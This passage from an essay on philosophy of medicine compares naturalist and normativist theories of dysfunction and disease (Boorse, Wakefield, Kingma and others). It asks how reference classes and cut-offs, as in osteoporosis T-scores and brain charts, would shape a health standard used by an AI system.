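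Boorse (2024), in *Wakefield's Harm-Based Critique of the Biostatistical Theory*, gives a more realistic example. Pathologists define emphysema by a kind of damage to the air spaces of the lungs. By that definition, up to half the population may have it, mostly without symptoms. In a health survey, only 18 in 1,000 people said a health care provider had ever told them they had emphysema. An AI system that treated every dysfunction as a harm would count everyone who meets the pathologists' definition as harmed, including people without symptoms.

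### The selected-effects account

On the selected-effects account, the function of hearts is to pump blood because ancestors whose hearts pumped well left more descendants, which is why people have hearts today. A heart is dysfunctional if it can't do what hearts were selected to do.

In *Evolution, dysfunction and disease*, Griffiths and Matthewson defend this account against the common view that Boorse's theory is the naturalist's best option. They emphasise that, in the account's current version, a trait's function depends on the selection that has recently maintained it, not on how the trait first arose. An organ that evolved for one purpose can therefore have a different function now.

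The selected-effects account identifies the heart's function but has no cut-off at 2.5 per cent. On this account, the woman's heart, which pumps 3.6 litres a minute, is at the low end of the normal range if it supplies her body at rest and responds to exertion as natural selection shaped hearts to do. It is dysfunctional if her tissues run short of blood. Boorse's theory and the selected-effects account could therefore classify her heart differently, even with the same measurements.

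It isn't clear that natural selection sets a standard for how much pumping is enough. The philosopher Peter Schwartz objects that selection might favour a particular ejection fraction, a measure of the heart's pumping efficiency, in a population with weak hearts and work against the same fraction in a population with excellent ones. Griffiths and Matthewson agree that defenders of the account have neglected this problem. They reply that organisms have limited resources to divide among many traits, so a heart need not be the best possible, and that evolutionary biology has models of such trade-offs. Those models may well be the right place to look for a standard, but Griffiths and Matthewson don't derive a cut-off for hearts.

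### Wakefield's two conditions

Wakefield uses the selected-effects account in his harmful dysfunction analysis. In the version from 1992 that Maung quotes, a condition is a disorder if and only if it meets both of these conditions:

- *The value criterion:* the condition causes some harm to the person, or deprives the person of a benefit, by the standards of the person's culture.
- *The explanatory criterion:* a mechanism inside the person can't carry out its natural function, and this failure produces the condition. A natural function is an effect that helps to explain, in evolutionary terms, why the mechanism exists and is built the way it is.

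Wakefield intends only the explanatory criterion to be factual. Suppose the woman's heart can't do what hearts were naturally selected to do, and this leaves her too breathless to walk to work. She has a dysfunction, and if her culture regards such breathlessness as harmful, she also has a disorder. If the same failure didn't harm her, she would have a dysfunction but no disorder.

The harm has to be to the person, not just to others, but the person doesn't decide whether it counts as harm. Maung notes that in a society that prizes parenthood, blocked fallopian tubes can be a disorder even in a woman who has never wanted children.

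Wakefield (2014), in *The Biostatistical Theory Versus the Harmful Dysfunction Analysis, Part 1*, stresses his agreement with Boorse that every disorder involves a dysfunction and that dysfunction is a factual matter. They disagree about whether disorder requires harm and about what functions are, but Wakefield thinks that in practice their theories classify functions and dysfunctions similarly enough for many purposes. Boorse accepts that any theory of disorder that requires a biological dysfunction has nearly all the benefits of his own, including protection against political abuse of medical language.

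### Organs that respond normally to poison

In 2010 Kingma raised a problem for Boorse's theory. It starts from the fact that how hard an organ should work depends on the situation. A healthy gut, for example, digests nothing when it is empty. So it seems that one should compare an organ only with other organs in the same situation.

But comparing an organ with others in the same situation gives the wrong result for poisoning. After a paracetamol overdose, a liver may work far below the usual level, yet as well as livers typically do after such an overdose, so it counts as normal. If its current activity is compared with that of all livers instead, it is clearly dysfunctional, but then an empty gut also counts as dysfunctional, because it is digesting less than the average gut.

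Boorse's clause about environmental agents does not solve the original problem of separating damage from healthy responses. Paracetamol is an environmental agent, but so is cold air, which makes fingers clumsier by narrowing their blood vessels, and that narrowing is a healthy response.

Hausman's solution is to compare what organs *can* do rather than what they are doing. The empty gut could still digest a meal, but the poisoned liver has lost some of its capacity and couldn't do what typical livers can do in ordinary circumstances. The gut therefore counts as normal and the liver doesn't, which is the right result. This solution also fits Boorse's definition, which always required that organs be ready to perform their functions.

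Sleep is a harder case for Hausman, and Kingma has used both sleep and reproductive processes to argue against him. A sleeping man can't spot a threat or run from it, while most men in his reference class can at any given moment. One could reply that the sleeper keeps these capacities because he can wake up. Hausman would then need a rule for how quickly, or by what route, a capacity must return, because a mildly poisoned liver can recover too.

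Garson and Piccinini (2014), in *Functions must be performed at appropriate rates in appropriate situations*, instead build the situation into the definition of function. Their definitions go roughly like this:

- Doing Y is a function of part X if X has a non-negligible chance of contributing to survival or inclusive fitness (success in passing on one's genes, including through relatives), and a non-negligible chance of doing so by means of Y.
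- The appropriate situations for Y are the smallest set that includes almost all the situations in which X's doing Y makes such a contribution.
- The appropriate rate is about zero outside those situations. Inside them, it is a rate that contributes adequately, compared with the other rates that are physiologically possible for X.
- X is dysfunctional if there is at least one appropriate situation in which it can't do Y at the appropriate rate.

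An empty gut is not dysfunctional, because its appropriate rate of digestion is about zero. A liver poisoned by an overdose is dysfunctional if it can't clear toxins at an adequate rate, because clearing them would help the person survive. This is true even if most livers would do no better.

This definition depends heavily on what "physiologically possible" means. It presumably means possible for organs of that kind in some wider group of people. It can't mean possible for the particular organ, since, as Griffiths and Matthewson point out, badly damaged heart muscle is dysfunctional precisely because it can't contract properly. Even on this wider reading, if no human liver could cope with a certain dose, it is unclear whether a liver that fails to cope is dysfunctional or is doing the best that livers can. Griffiths and Matthewson complain that people can adjust such open terms to get the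 verdict they already had in mind.

Neither answer is complete, but both cover ordinary overdoses, which leave the liver unable to do its everyday work. Hausman's is probably more useful as a standard of harm, because harming an organ usually means reducing its capacity.

### Unknown histories and past environments

Kingma also objects that the selected-effects account makes functions unknowable, because nobody can recover the evolutionary history of most traits. Griffiths and Matthewson reply that recent selection is easier to establish than remote origins. For many body parts, such as the kidneys, it is obvious how survival or reproduction would suffer if they stopped working, and that this has helped keep them in the population.

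Hausman worries that the liver might do some essential things only as side effects of what natural selection kept it for, so they wouldn't count as its functions. Griffiths and Matthewson think this misunderstands selection. If an effect makes the organism more likely to survive, it strengthens the selection that maintains the liver, so it is one of the liver's functions.

Their defence is weaker for parts that may have no recent function, such as the appendix. Appendicitis is surely a disorder, but a part with no function can't fail to perform it. Wakefield replies that the inflamed tissues of the appendix are dysfunctional. Griffiths and Matthewson sympathise with this reply but find it rather ad hoc. If inflamed tissue is enough to count as a dysfunction, the requirement for one becomes almost trivial. This hardly matters for an AI system, which would detect the inflammation either way.

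A changing environment also makes it hard to say when a trait loses its function. In Boorse's example, industrial pollution has blackened the trees in a wood, so pale moths that were once well hidden are now easy to see, and dark moths have begun to spread. Griffiths and Matthewson answer that functions change gradually, so there is no exact moment when camouflage stops being the function of pale wings, and that a boundary can be vague without being arbitrary.

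Their main human example is lactase, the enzyme that digests lactose, the sugar in milk. Mammals normally stop producing it after weaning, and most human populations keep this pattern. In northern Europe and some other places where milk became important to adults, natural selection favoured people who kept producing it. So an adult who can't digest lactose has a dysfunction if her ancestors came from northern Europe, but not if they came from East Asia. For people of mixed ancestry there may be no definite answer.

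Two people who lack the same enzyme could therefore get the same stomach ache from milk, even though the missing enzyme is a dysfunction in only one of them. Griffiths and Matthewson came to think that the stomach ache itself might be pathological whatever its cause, which is a sensible correction. They also say that a doctor could advise both people to avoid milk. If so, an AI system giving that advice has little need to know whether the missing enzyme is a dysfunction.

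### Conditions that nearly everyone has

Boorse's theory has the opposite difficulty, because it defines normal function by the current population. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an inherited defect spread until the average heart pumped only 3.6 litres a minute. The woman whose heart pumps 3.6 litres would move from the lowest 1 per cent to the middle of her class, and her heart would no longer be dysfunctional, although nothing in her body had changed. Boorse accepts that his theory leaves no room for a universal genetic disease. The selected-effects account, by contrast, allows every heart in a population to be dysfunctional at once.

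Some real conditions only appear to raise the same difficulty. Nearly everyone gets tooth decay, but not in the same place, so a tooth with a cavity still works less well than the same tooth does in most people. Boorse's clause about environmental agents also lets him count widespread damage from pollution as a disease.

Ageing is a serious problem for Boorse's theory. If most people of eighty have osteoarthritis, the theory counts worn and painful joints as normal at that age. Boorse has at times accepted this and said that medicine is wrong to call such conditions pathological unless they are worse than is usual for the person's age. In 2014 he considered using young adults as the standard instead. Griffiths and Matthewson object that this would make much of normal childhood and normal ageing pathological. The objection about childhood fails if, as Boorse suggested, young adults are the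 standard only for other adults. But he would still need a reason for choosing young adults, other than that it gives the answer doctors expect.

The selected-effects account does better here because it can distinguish age-related dysfunctions from age-related adaptations. Joints stiffen in old age although natural selection never favoured stiff joints. Genes that help people early in life can spread even if they do damage later, when people have fewer children left to have. So osteoarthritis is a dysfunction however common it becomes. Menopause, by contrast, may be an adaptation rather than a dysfunction. According to the "grandmother hypothesis", it evolved because older women who stopped having children could help raise their grandchildren. But a developer who used the selected-effects account would have to wait for biologists to settle that hypothesis.

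Hausman tries to solve the problem without evolutionary history, by giving statistics a smaller role. In some environments people can easily have teeth free of decay, so he takes such teeth as the standard for healthy teeth even if few people have them. He counts a level of functioning as pathological, however common, if it seriously threatens the goals of a bodily system and people can readily do better. He compares people with the median only between these limits. This improves on relying on statistics alone, but what people can readily attain depends partly on dentistry and diet, so the standard may change as these improve.

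### What a machine would need to know

| Theory | To identify a part's function | To judge a particular person |
|---|---|---|
| Biostatistical theory | What the part typically contributes to survival and reproduction in the reference class | The person's age and sex, how efficiently the part can work, and how efficiently it works in others of the class |
| Garson and Piccinini's version | The same, and the situations in which the contribution occurs | What the part can do in each of those situations, and what rates are physiologically possible |
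| Selected-effects account | Which effects have recently kept the part in the population | Whether the part can still produce those effects, and sometimes the person's ancestry |
| Harmful dysfunction analysis | The same as for the selected-effects account | The same, and whether the person's culture regards the results as harmful |

Under any of these theories, experts could enter the functions of the main organs once for all users, so a machine would not have to discover them. The lists would be nearly the same for each theory. Judging whether a particular person has a dysfunction takes much more data.

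Normal ranges don't measure how efficiently an organ works, although laboratories publish them for so many measurements that the biostatistical theory can seem the easiest to apply. Hausman gives the normal range for one thyroid hormone, T3, as 0.8 to 1.8 micrograms per litre of blood serum. A machine with only this range could flag readings of 0.6 and 2.2 as unusual, but it couldn't determine which thyroid was working worse. Nor could it determine whether the thyroid was at fault, since the pituitary gland controls the thyroid's output and might be sending the wrong signal. It would also need data on how the thyroid responds to that signal and how each hormone level affects the rest of the body.

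The selected-effects account relies less on population statistics, but a machine would still need a threshold for how much of the selected effect is enough, such as how much blood a heart must pump. Doctors could supply thresholds based on what happens to patients who fall below them. The machine would then use evolutionary theory to determine what hearts are for and clinical data to determine whether a particular heart is failing.

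Only the harmful dysfunction analysis requires data about values. Wakefield judges harm by the standards of the person's culture, so a chatbot couldn't establish that a condition is harmful just by asking the user whether it bothers her. The developer would need evidence of those standards and a way to decide which culture's standards apply to a user who has lived in several.

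## Can the comparison group and the cut-off be chosen without values?

Anyone who applies Boorse's theory has to choose a reference class and a cut-off. Changing either can reclassify a healthy organ as dysfunctional without any change in the body. If only values can settle these choices, the theory is less neutral than it looks, and so is any standard of harm that relies on it.

### Why some groups can't be reference classes

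The best-known version of this objection comes from Kingma (2007), in *What is it to be healthy?*. She first shows that the theory needs reference classes. A testosterone level that is normal for men usually indicates disease in a woman, so comparing everyone with the whole species would give the wrong answer.

But the theory can't allow just any class either. If we compare heavy drinkers only with other heavy drinkers, their damaged livers are typical and so count as normal. If we compare blind people only with other blind people, their eyes count as normal too.

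Boorse can't justify excluding these classes by saying that liver damage and blindness are disorders while being female or forty is not, because his theory is supposed to explain what makes something a disorder. He needs some other fact that separates these classes from those based on sex or age.

His answer is that a reference class must be "a natural class of organisms of uniform functional design". Kingma argues that none of the key words does the job:

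- *Natural* could mean occurring in nature, but groups of people with a disease occur in nature too. It could mean common, but short-sightedness is common, while queen bees are rare and surely need a class of their own. Or it could mean that the class is a natural kind, a grouping that exists independently of how people classify things. Kingma doesn't see how men could be a natural kind if people with Down's syndrome are not, since in both cases a genetic structure produces the recognisable features.
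- *Uniform* means that the members are alike. People with the same genetic syndrome are also alike, which helps doctors to recognise it.
- *Design* could mean what is innate or written in the genes, but so is Huntington's disease. It could mean what natural selection maintains, but selection also helps to maintain sickle-cell anaemia. Boorse, in any case, denies that evolution is relevant to health.

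Kingma tests the words "natural", "uniform" and "designed" one at a time, and one could reply that a class has to be all three at once. *On the Limits of Kingma's Critique of Boorse's Bio-Statistical Theory* raises a similar objection, that her argument about uniformity commits a "decomposition fallacy". But testing the words together doesn't obviously exclude people with Down's syndrome, who form a class that occurs in nature, has recognisably similar members and has a genetic basis. To exclude them, Boorse would probably have to define design by what selection has favoured, which would move him towards the selected-effects account.

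### Homosexuality as a test case

Kingma then imagines a rival theory identical to Boorse's except that it also divides people by sexual orientation. On Boorse's theory, homosexuality in men is a disease in his sense because it interferes with reproductive function that is statistically typical of men. The rival theory compares gay men with other gay men, so it counts them as normal. The two theories do not differ on any biological fact, and neither contains an evaluative word. Kingma concludes that we cannot determine from empirical facts which theory is right, and that preferring one may reflect ideas about normal sexual attraction.

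Boorse accepts what his theory implies about homosexuality, but denies that this makes homosexuality bad or gives anyone a reason to treat it. The biological proposal can't use this defence, because it equates causing dysfunction with doing harm. With Boorse's reference classes, it would imply that whatever makes people gay harms them. Few developers would accept that conclusion. Most would change the reference classes instead, because they already reject it.

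The American Psychiatric Association decided in 1973 to stop classifying homosexuality as a mental disorder. Boorse reports that the psychiatrist Robert Spitzer justified the decision by arguing that homosexuality need not be harmful, whether or not it involves a dysfunction. Wakefield thinks this reasoning is coherent, since his theory requires both dysfunction and harm for a disorder, and a society's view of what is harmful can change. Boorse replies that the rest of medicine recognises many harmless disorders, and that if psychiatry does require harm, this is a reason to doubt that it is a medical specialty.

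Spitzer's justification has become less secure. Amoretti and Lalumera point out that, since its fifth edition, the association's diagnostic manual has treated harm as usual in a disorder but not required. The absence of harm is therefore no longer enough to show that homosexuality is not a disorder. The natural alternative is to appeal to the absence of dysfunction, but on Boorse's theory, whether there is a dysfunction depends on the reference class.

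### Replies to Kingma

Kingma expected Boorse to repeat his 1997 reply to a similar objection. He had argued that choosing to build a house of wood rather than concrete is evaluative, but this doesn't make "wood" an evaluative concept. In the same way, physicians might have chosen to study something other than health, and the concept of health would still be value-free.

Kingma accepts this, but she points out that people want to use the theory to decide whether a disputed condition is a disease. If they have to answer that question before they can choose the theory, they learn nothing from it. A developer is in the position of the builder, who still has to choose what to build with even though the concept of wood may be neutral.

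In 2014 Boorse replied that a class defined by species, sex and age "could hardly be a more biologically natural choice". Broadbent grants that this class is fairly natural, but he thinks other classes are natural too, and that Boorse needs to explain why judgements about health should use this one. According to Kingma, Boorse's 1977 theory also divided people by race, but the 1997 version doesn't.

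Werkhoven (2020), in *Health and Reference Classes*, offers a more developed defence, with several parts.

He first denies that the theory is circular. A definition is circular if one can't understand it without understanding the term it defines, but anyone can understand "statistically normal for her age and sex" without knowing what health is. Philosophers also routinely use clear cases to justify a definition, as when they test a theory of causation on obvious causes and effects. This reply seems right, but it only helps with the clear cases.

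He also argues that one can choose between theories without relying on values. Boorse's theory is simpler than a rival with an extra reference class, and it fits the clear cases better than a rival that makes short-sightedness normal. A constructivist could answer that a case may be clear only because everyone shares the relevant values. The philosopher Philip Kitcher, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes constructivists as holding that agreement sometimes arises this way. This hardly matters for the biological proposal, which only has to avoid *contested* values. If nobody thinks that heavy drinkers' livers are fine, a developer can safely refuse to give heavy drinkers their own reference class.

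Werkhoven admits that neither clear cases nor simplicity alone can settle a dispute between two theories that differ only over a contentious condition. So he proposes that a condition can't define a reference class if it makes sense to ask whether that condition is pathological. To find out whether short-sightedness is pathological, we have to compare short-sighted people with people who see clearly. The same goes for homosexuality. He thinks species and sex can define reference classes because it is odd to ask whether it is healthy to be a parrot or a woman.

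I think this is the best of the replies, but it has two problems. It rules out Kingma's rival theory and so leaves us with Boorse's verdict on homosexuality, which is unacceptable in a standard of harm. It is also unclear whether age satisfies Werkhoven's rule. Werkhoven concedes that one can, in a sense, ask whether it is healthy to be a certain age, but replies that people don't typically ask this about, say, being in one's early forties. People do ask it about old age, and some doctors regard ageing itself as a disease. If it is sensible to ask whether being old is healthy, Werkhoven's rule seems to forbid comparing old people only with each other.

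Hershenov (2020), in *A naturalist response to Kingma's critique of naturalist accounts of disease*, defends Boorse's choice of goals and classes, arguing that neither requires circular reasoning or value judgements. Even if he is right, it is unclear whether doctors choose their comparison groups on such grounds.

### Which bones are normal at seventy-five?

Boorse says he is analysing a concept that medicine already uses, and that rival concepts of disease "exist only in the minds of philosophers". Binney (2022), in *Osteoporosis and risk of fracture*, tests this claim by looking at how doctors diagnose osteoporosis, a disease that makes bones weak and easily broken.

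Doctors measure bone density with a scan and convert it into a *T-score*, the number of standard deviations by which the patient differs from the average young adult. The World Health Organization (WHO) set these categories in 1994:

- Down to 1 standard deviation below the young-adult average is normal.
- Between 1 and 2.5 below is low bone mass.
- 2.5 or more below is osteoporosis.

Suppose a 75-year-old woman's bone density is 2.6 standard deviations below the young-adult average but only 0.6 below the average for women her age. She has osteoporosis by the medical rule but is normal by Boorse's, since he would compare her with women of about 75. If bone density follows a bell curve, about 27 per cent of women her age have less dense bones than she does, compared with about 0.5 per cent of young women.

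The average woman of 75 is then 2 standard deviations below the young-adult average, so even she has "low bone mass". If densities also vary as much among older women as among younger ones, about 31 per cent of women her age have osteoporosis.

Some doctors disliked the idea that nearly everyone who lives long enough gets the disease, and members of the public in a focus group thought it strange that "normal" did not depend on age. But the doctors mainly wanted to predict fractures. Fractures are common in old age, so a standard adjusted for age would miss many of the people at risk.

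The WHO has since gone further and now compares the bone density of men over 50 with that of white American *women* in their twenties. Men usually have larger bones, and the scan gives larger bones a higher density reading. But a man and a woman with the same reading have roughly the same risk of fracture.

Suppose, for illustration, that young men's bone density averages 1 standard deviation higher than young women's, with the same spread. A man whose bone density is 2 standard deviations below the young women's average is then 3 below the young men's. Doctors would diagnose him with osteoporosis if they compared him with young men, but would not diagnose a woman with the same bone density and the same fracture risk if they compared her with young women. Many doctors think it unreasonable to diagnose only one of them, so they use the same comparison group for both.

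Boorse recognised the problem that older women raise. His 2014 idea of judging older people against young adults could have a natural basis if old age is not a separate stage of human life. This might justify comparing old women with young women, but not old men with young women.

He could say instead that doctors use "osteoporosis" as a label for high risk, and that it isn't a disease in his sense. That would be consistent, but he would be correcting medical usage, and one of his main reasons for preferring his reference classes was that they fit medical usage.

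Binney concludes that an ethical intuition, that people with the same risk should get the same diagnosis, has overridden the idea of natural classes. This may overstate the role of ethics, because fracture risk is an empirical matter. A naturalist could say that doctors are tracking how well a bone resists breaking, regardless of whose bone it is. On this view, the case counts against Boorse's classes but not against naturalism. Hausman's version ranks levels of functioning before it uses statistics, so it could accommodate the case fairly easily, but it doesn't provide a reason for putting the line at 2.5.

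Children's bone density is a harder case for the naturalist. *Reference-Class Problems Are Real* (2024), also by Binney, finds that doctors who assess it also consider puberty, bone age, body size and muscle mass. They adjust these comparisons using what they already know about health and disease.

A small child has small bones, which give a low reading, so comparing her with children of her own size seems fairer. But if she is small because an illness has stunted her growth, that comparison may hide the effect of the illness. To decide whether to adjust for size, the doctor needs to know whether her size is itself a sign of disease, which is close to the circularity Kingma described.

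The choice of comparison group is a problem only when the group serves as a standard of normality. FRAX, a tool that estimates a patient's ten-year risk of fracture, uses sex, age, smoking, alcohol consumption, previous fractures and other factors. A prediction like this can use any group that improves its accuracy, because we can check it by seeing who breaks a bone. We have no such check for deciding which group a person ought to resemble. Heavy drinking raises a patient's estimated risk in FRAX, but if we compared her only with other drinkers, the damage would look normal.

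### Where to draw the line

Even with the right comparison group, someone has to decide how far below the average is too far. Schwartz (2007), in *Defining Dysfunction*, calls this the line-drawing problem. His example is Mr Smith, who is 70. An average heart pumps out about 60 per cent of its blood with each beat. After a heart attack, Mr Smith's heart pumped out about 50 per cent, which is still in the normal range. Now it pumps out 20 per cent, fluid is leaking into his lungs and he is short of breath. His heart is now clearly dysfunctional, but it is hard to say why the boundary should fall at one point between 50 and 20 per cent rather than another.

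Schwartz objects that natural selection doesn't determine where dysfunction begins. He imagines five inherited variants whose carriers leave on average 0.2, 0.5, 1, 2 and 5 offspring. Selection favours each variant over those with lower averages, which ranks the variants but doesn't set a cut-off below which they count as dysfunctional.

Statistics can supply a cut-off, but a fixed percentage gives odd results. If the worst 5 per cent of hearts in every reference class are dysfunctional, then 5 per cent of 20-year-old women have a dysfunctional heart, although heart failure is very rare among them. And if a kind of damage is common among 80-year-old men, at most 5 per cent of them can have it badly enough to count as dysfunctional.

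Schwartz proposes that the cut-off depend on consequences. Very few hearts are dysfunctional in a group where low pumping rarely does damage, but many are where it often does. He tries to define the relevant consequences without values, as effects that significantly reduce the organism's ability to do something that has long been standard for the species.

Kingma objects that a healthy organism sometimes has to suppress standard activities. Pregnancy, for example, stops ovulation, but nobody thinks this makes pregnancy a disorder. To exclude such cases, Schwartz might have to say that the consequences must be *bad*. The word "significantly" is also a problem. Mr Smith may be unable to climb a mountain, climb the stairs or get out of bed, and biology doesn't determine which of these losses is significant.

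The WHO's cut-off for osteoporosis shows what such a decision involves. The risk of fracture roughly doubles with each standard deviation that bone density falls below the young-adult average, without any sudden jump. The WHO's experts wanted to include as many as possible of the people who would break a bone, without including too many who never would. They chose 2.5 standard deviations below the average, which classified about 30 per cent of postmenopausal women as osteoporotic, roughly the share who would have a fracture at some point in their lives. They added that the cut-off might not suit every country, because there is no agreed definition of acceptable risk.

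On the assumptions used above for women of 75, moving the line has large effects:

| Cut-off, in standard deviations below the young-adult average | Women of 75 with osteoporosis | The woman at 2.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 50% | Osteoporosis |
| 2.5 | 31% | Osteoporosis |
| 3.0 | 16% | No osteoporosis |

A little decision theory shows where the value judgement enters. Suppose that a system warns people who are likely to break a bone. Let *p* be the probability that a particular person will break one, *M* the cost of failing to warn someone who does, and *F* the cost of warning someone who doesn't. Warning is better on average when

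*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *F*, or equivalently *p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

If a missed case is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the system should warn anyone whose risk is above about 9 per cent. If it is only four times as bad, the threshold is 20 per cent. Data can help to estimate a person's risk and show how often warnings lead to anxiety or unnecessary treatment, but they can't show how bad a year of needless worry is compared with a broken hip.

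Doctors sometimes make such trade-offs openly. Amoretti and Lalumera describe how a 2014 conference changed the system for grading prostate tumours. Under the old system, men with a score of 6 out of 10 naturally assumed their prognosis was intermediate, even though such tumours were often unlikely to do damage. The experts wanted both to make the grades more precise and to prevent overtreatment and needless fear.

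### Positions between naturalism and normativism

Several philosophers accept that values influence these choices but deny that this makes disease a matter of opinion.

Amoretti and Lalumera call their version *value-conscious naturalism*. They compare disease with other scientific concepts that involve values, such as the underlying cause of death, which doctors have to name on death certificates. The WHO's rules for choosing this cause are designed to help with prevention, so they can favour an infectious disease such as COVID-19 when the evidence fits other causes equally well.

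Values of this kind typically enter through data about whole populations, such as how much a treatment benefits patients on average. Someone with slightly raised blood pressure can therefore have a disease even if it never bothers him. The diagnosis does not depend on personal whim, but an AI system that used it could count people as harmed under a standard they did not help set and might reject.

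Thorell allows values to guide which facts scientists attend to, and calls her position *subjectively salient naturalism*. She borrows the example of someone who inherits 20,000 books and could arrange them by author, size, colour or subject. No arrangement is the true one, but once the owner picks one, where each book goes is a matter of fact. Body mass index is similar. Weight divided by height squared has no special importance in nature, but everybody has a body mass index whether or not anyone calculates it.

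Thorell still limits what can count as a disease. She requires a definition to be useful for scientific explanation and prediction, which excludes one based on, say, the ratio of a person's IQ to the length of her nose. She also suggests separate concepts of health for survival and for reproduction. Homosexuality might reduce reproductive health in this technical sense, but it shouldn't affect survival health. Given the history of discrimination, she thinks it may be better not to use the word "disease" for such scientific concepts.

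Thorell's view fits the choice of reference class better than the choice of cut-off. The woman of 75 is 2.6 standard deviations below one average and 0.6 below another, and both facts are scientifically useful. But Thorell also holds that dysfunction can be specified without using values, and that part of her view fails if the cut-off depends on which consequences are bad.

Broadbent instead gives up objectivity, proposing that health is a *secondary property*, like colour. Wavelengths of light exist whether or not anyone sees them, but redness also depends on how human eyes respond. Similarly, how much an organ contributes to survival is an objective fact, but it counts as health because people respond to it in a certain way. This response needn't involve values any more than seeing red does.

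Broadbent suggests that the response evolved because it was useful. Parents who worried that their baby couldn't walk would have wasted effort, since babies normally learn to walk later. Worrying that an old person ran slowly would have been equally pointless, since nobody could do anything about it. This would explain why people compare each other by age without appealing to values. He stresses that this explanation is only a sketch.

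The osteoporosis case makes it doubtful that this can guide a developer. The focus group and the WHO responded differently to the same facts about old bones, so it isn't obvious whose response defines health. Doctors can now reduce the risk of fractures, so the reason Broadbent gives for not worrying about the effects of age is weaker than it was in the Stone Age. Explaining why humans acquired a concept doesn't show that a machine should use it.

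### What a developer still has to decide

Kingma thinks Boorse can keep a more modest claim, that once somebody has fixed the reference classes, reaching a verdict from the facts of a case requires no further value judgements under his theory. This is still useful if the cut-off is fixed as well. Two hospitals that use the same classes and cut-offs will reach the same verdict from the same scan, even if their staff disagree about what makes life go well. A developer can also test whether software applies the rule correctly, which is much harder with an instruction such as "avoid what is bad for people".

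The developer has to choose the comparison group and the cut-off before the system can use them, and a choice that looks technical can settle a disputed question. *Justificatory explanations in machine learning* raises Kingma's problem for an app that assesses snoring, whose designers have to decide whom to compare a snorer with. For many organs, every sensible comparison group and cut-off gives the same result. A heart that pumps out only 20 per cent of its blood with each beat is failing by any of them. The choice matters most in cases such as homosexuality and the effects of old age, where people's values also differ.

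A developer can sometimes avoid choosing. Software that reads the older woman's scan could report both comparisons along with her ten-year risk of fracture, and let her and her doctor decide whether to treat her. But if a system has to act on its own and must avoid making bones weaker than normal, its developer has to specify whether normal means the bones of a woman of 25 or of 75.

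## Can a machine learn from data what is normal?

A developer who hopes a machine can find a comparison group and a cut-off in data still has to decide a lot before the machine learns anything. *Justificatory explanations in machine learning*, by Casacuberta, Guersenzvaig and Moyano-Fernández, illustrates this with an app that tracks snoring. Loud snoring and frequent *apnoeas*, pauses in which a sleeper stops or nearly stops breathing, can point to high blood pressure, heart conditions or a risk of stroke. What the app should do about these signs depends on what its developers think health is.

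### Three versions of a snoring app

If the developers follow Boorse's biostatistical theory, the app needs mostly biological data, such as snoring sounds, heart rate, weight and age. It compares users with people of the same age and sex and warns those who snore unusually loudly or stop breathing unusually often.

The World Health Organization defines health as "complete physical, mental and social well-being". No microphone can measure that, so Casacuberta and colleagues expect developers who adopt this definition to resort to *proxies*, measurements that stand in for well-being. Hardly anyone has complete well-being, so the app would also need a cut-off that the definition doesn't provide.

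A third team might follow the capabilities approach, which defines health as a person's real ability to take part in certain basic human activities. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum's list of central capabilities includes bodily integrity, affiliation with other people and play. This team might decide that housing, diet and opportunities to exercise affect a user's health more than snoring does, and stop recording snoring.

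| Concept of health | What the app measures | What it compares the user with | When it warns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biostatistical theory | Snoring, apnoeas, heart rate, weight | People of the same age and sex | When a reading is unusually bad for that group |
| World Health Organization | Proxies for well-being | Complete well-being | Almost always, unless the developers add a cut-off |
| Capabilities approach | Housing, diet, work, opportunities to exercise | A minimum that a decent life requires | When the user falls below the minimum |

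A machine could learn to recognise an apnoea from enough labelled recordings, but the recordings don't show whether the app should listen for apnoeas or ask about housing.

The usual warning level, more than five apnoeas an hour, is a sign of risk, not simply a distance from the average. If most men of 70 had six apnoeas an hour, six would be normal for their age and sex on Boorse's theory, but an app with the usual warning level would still alert them.

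The biostatistical version needs less sensitive information, and medical records already contain most of it. The capabilities version might need data about users' lifestyles and emotional lives, and nobody has a good way to turn "being able to play" into a number. Casacuberta and colleagues still worry that the simpler app would look more precise than it is, because it would keep getting better at the one thing it measures while missing people whose health problems have social causes. They recommend that developers publish a short statement of what they mean by health and how it shaped their decisions. This would let other people see and dispute the choice of definition, though it wouldn't make that choice neutral.

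### How brain charts score a person

Brain researchers leave more of the work to the computer. In *normative modelling*, they estimate how a measurement varies in a reference population and then locate each new person within that variation, much as a paediatrician uses a growth chart for height. The method has roughly four steps:

1. Measure something, such as the volume of a brain region, in scans of many people.
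2. Fit curves that describe how the average and the spread of this measurement change with age, for each sex.
3. Correct for differences between scanners.
4. Compare a new person's measurement with the distribution for that person's age and sex.

Here is an example with invented numbers. Suppose that the hippocampus, a region important for memory, has an average volume of 3.5 millilitres in women of 70, with a standard deviation of 0.4, and that volumes follow a bell curve. A woman of 70 has a hippocampus of 2.7 millilitres. Her score is

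(2.7 − 3.5) / 0.4 = −2

This puts her at a centile of about 0.02, so roughly 2 per cent of women her age have a smaller hippocampus. On the scale used in *Medication and atypical brain maturation in psychosis*, 0.5 is the median for a person's age and sex. If the average at 85 is 3.1 millilitres with the same spread, a woman of 85 with the same volume has a score of −1 and a centile of about 0.16. The computer learns these curves from the scans, but the researchers chose to adjust for age.

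In *Brain charts for the human lifespan*, Bethlehem and colleagues (2022) fitted such curves to 123,984 scans of 101,457 people, from 115 days after conception to the age of 100. They acknowledged that brain-imaging studies don't represent the diversity of the world's population. According to the commentary *Neuroimaging brain growth charts*, they also thought the charts were better suited to research than to clinical use, partly because the dataset contained relatively few repeated scans of the same people.

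Researchers have since extended the method. *Generalizable MRI normative modelling to detect age-inappropriate neurodegeneration* (2025) charted the thickness of the brain's outer layer and the volumes of two deeper regions, using data from 56,173 people. Its aim was to detect shrinkage beyond what is normal for a person's age. *White matter micro- and macrostructure brain charts for the human lifespan* (2026) produced similar charts for white matter, the tissue that connects brain regions.

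### Patients who deviate in different places

Scans of patients with schizophrenia mostly deviate from the charts in different places, which suggests that the disorder isn't a failure of one particular brain region. Wolfers and colleagues reported in 2018 that patients with the same diagnosis share few extreme deviations. *Replicating extensive brain structural heterogeneity in individuals with schizophrenia and bipolar disorder* (Wolfers, Rokicki and colleagues, 2021) confirmed how much such patients differ from each other.

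Comparing group averages can hide differences between patients. If ten patients each have shrinkage in just one brain region, and the region is different for each patient, the group average will show slight shrinkage in all ten regions, a pattern that none of the patients has. *Conceptualizing mental disorders as deviations from normative functioning* (2019), a review of early studies, found that individual deviations can look very different from the average difference between patients and healthy people.

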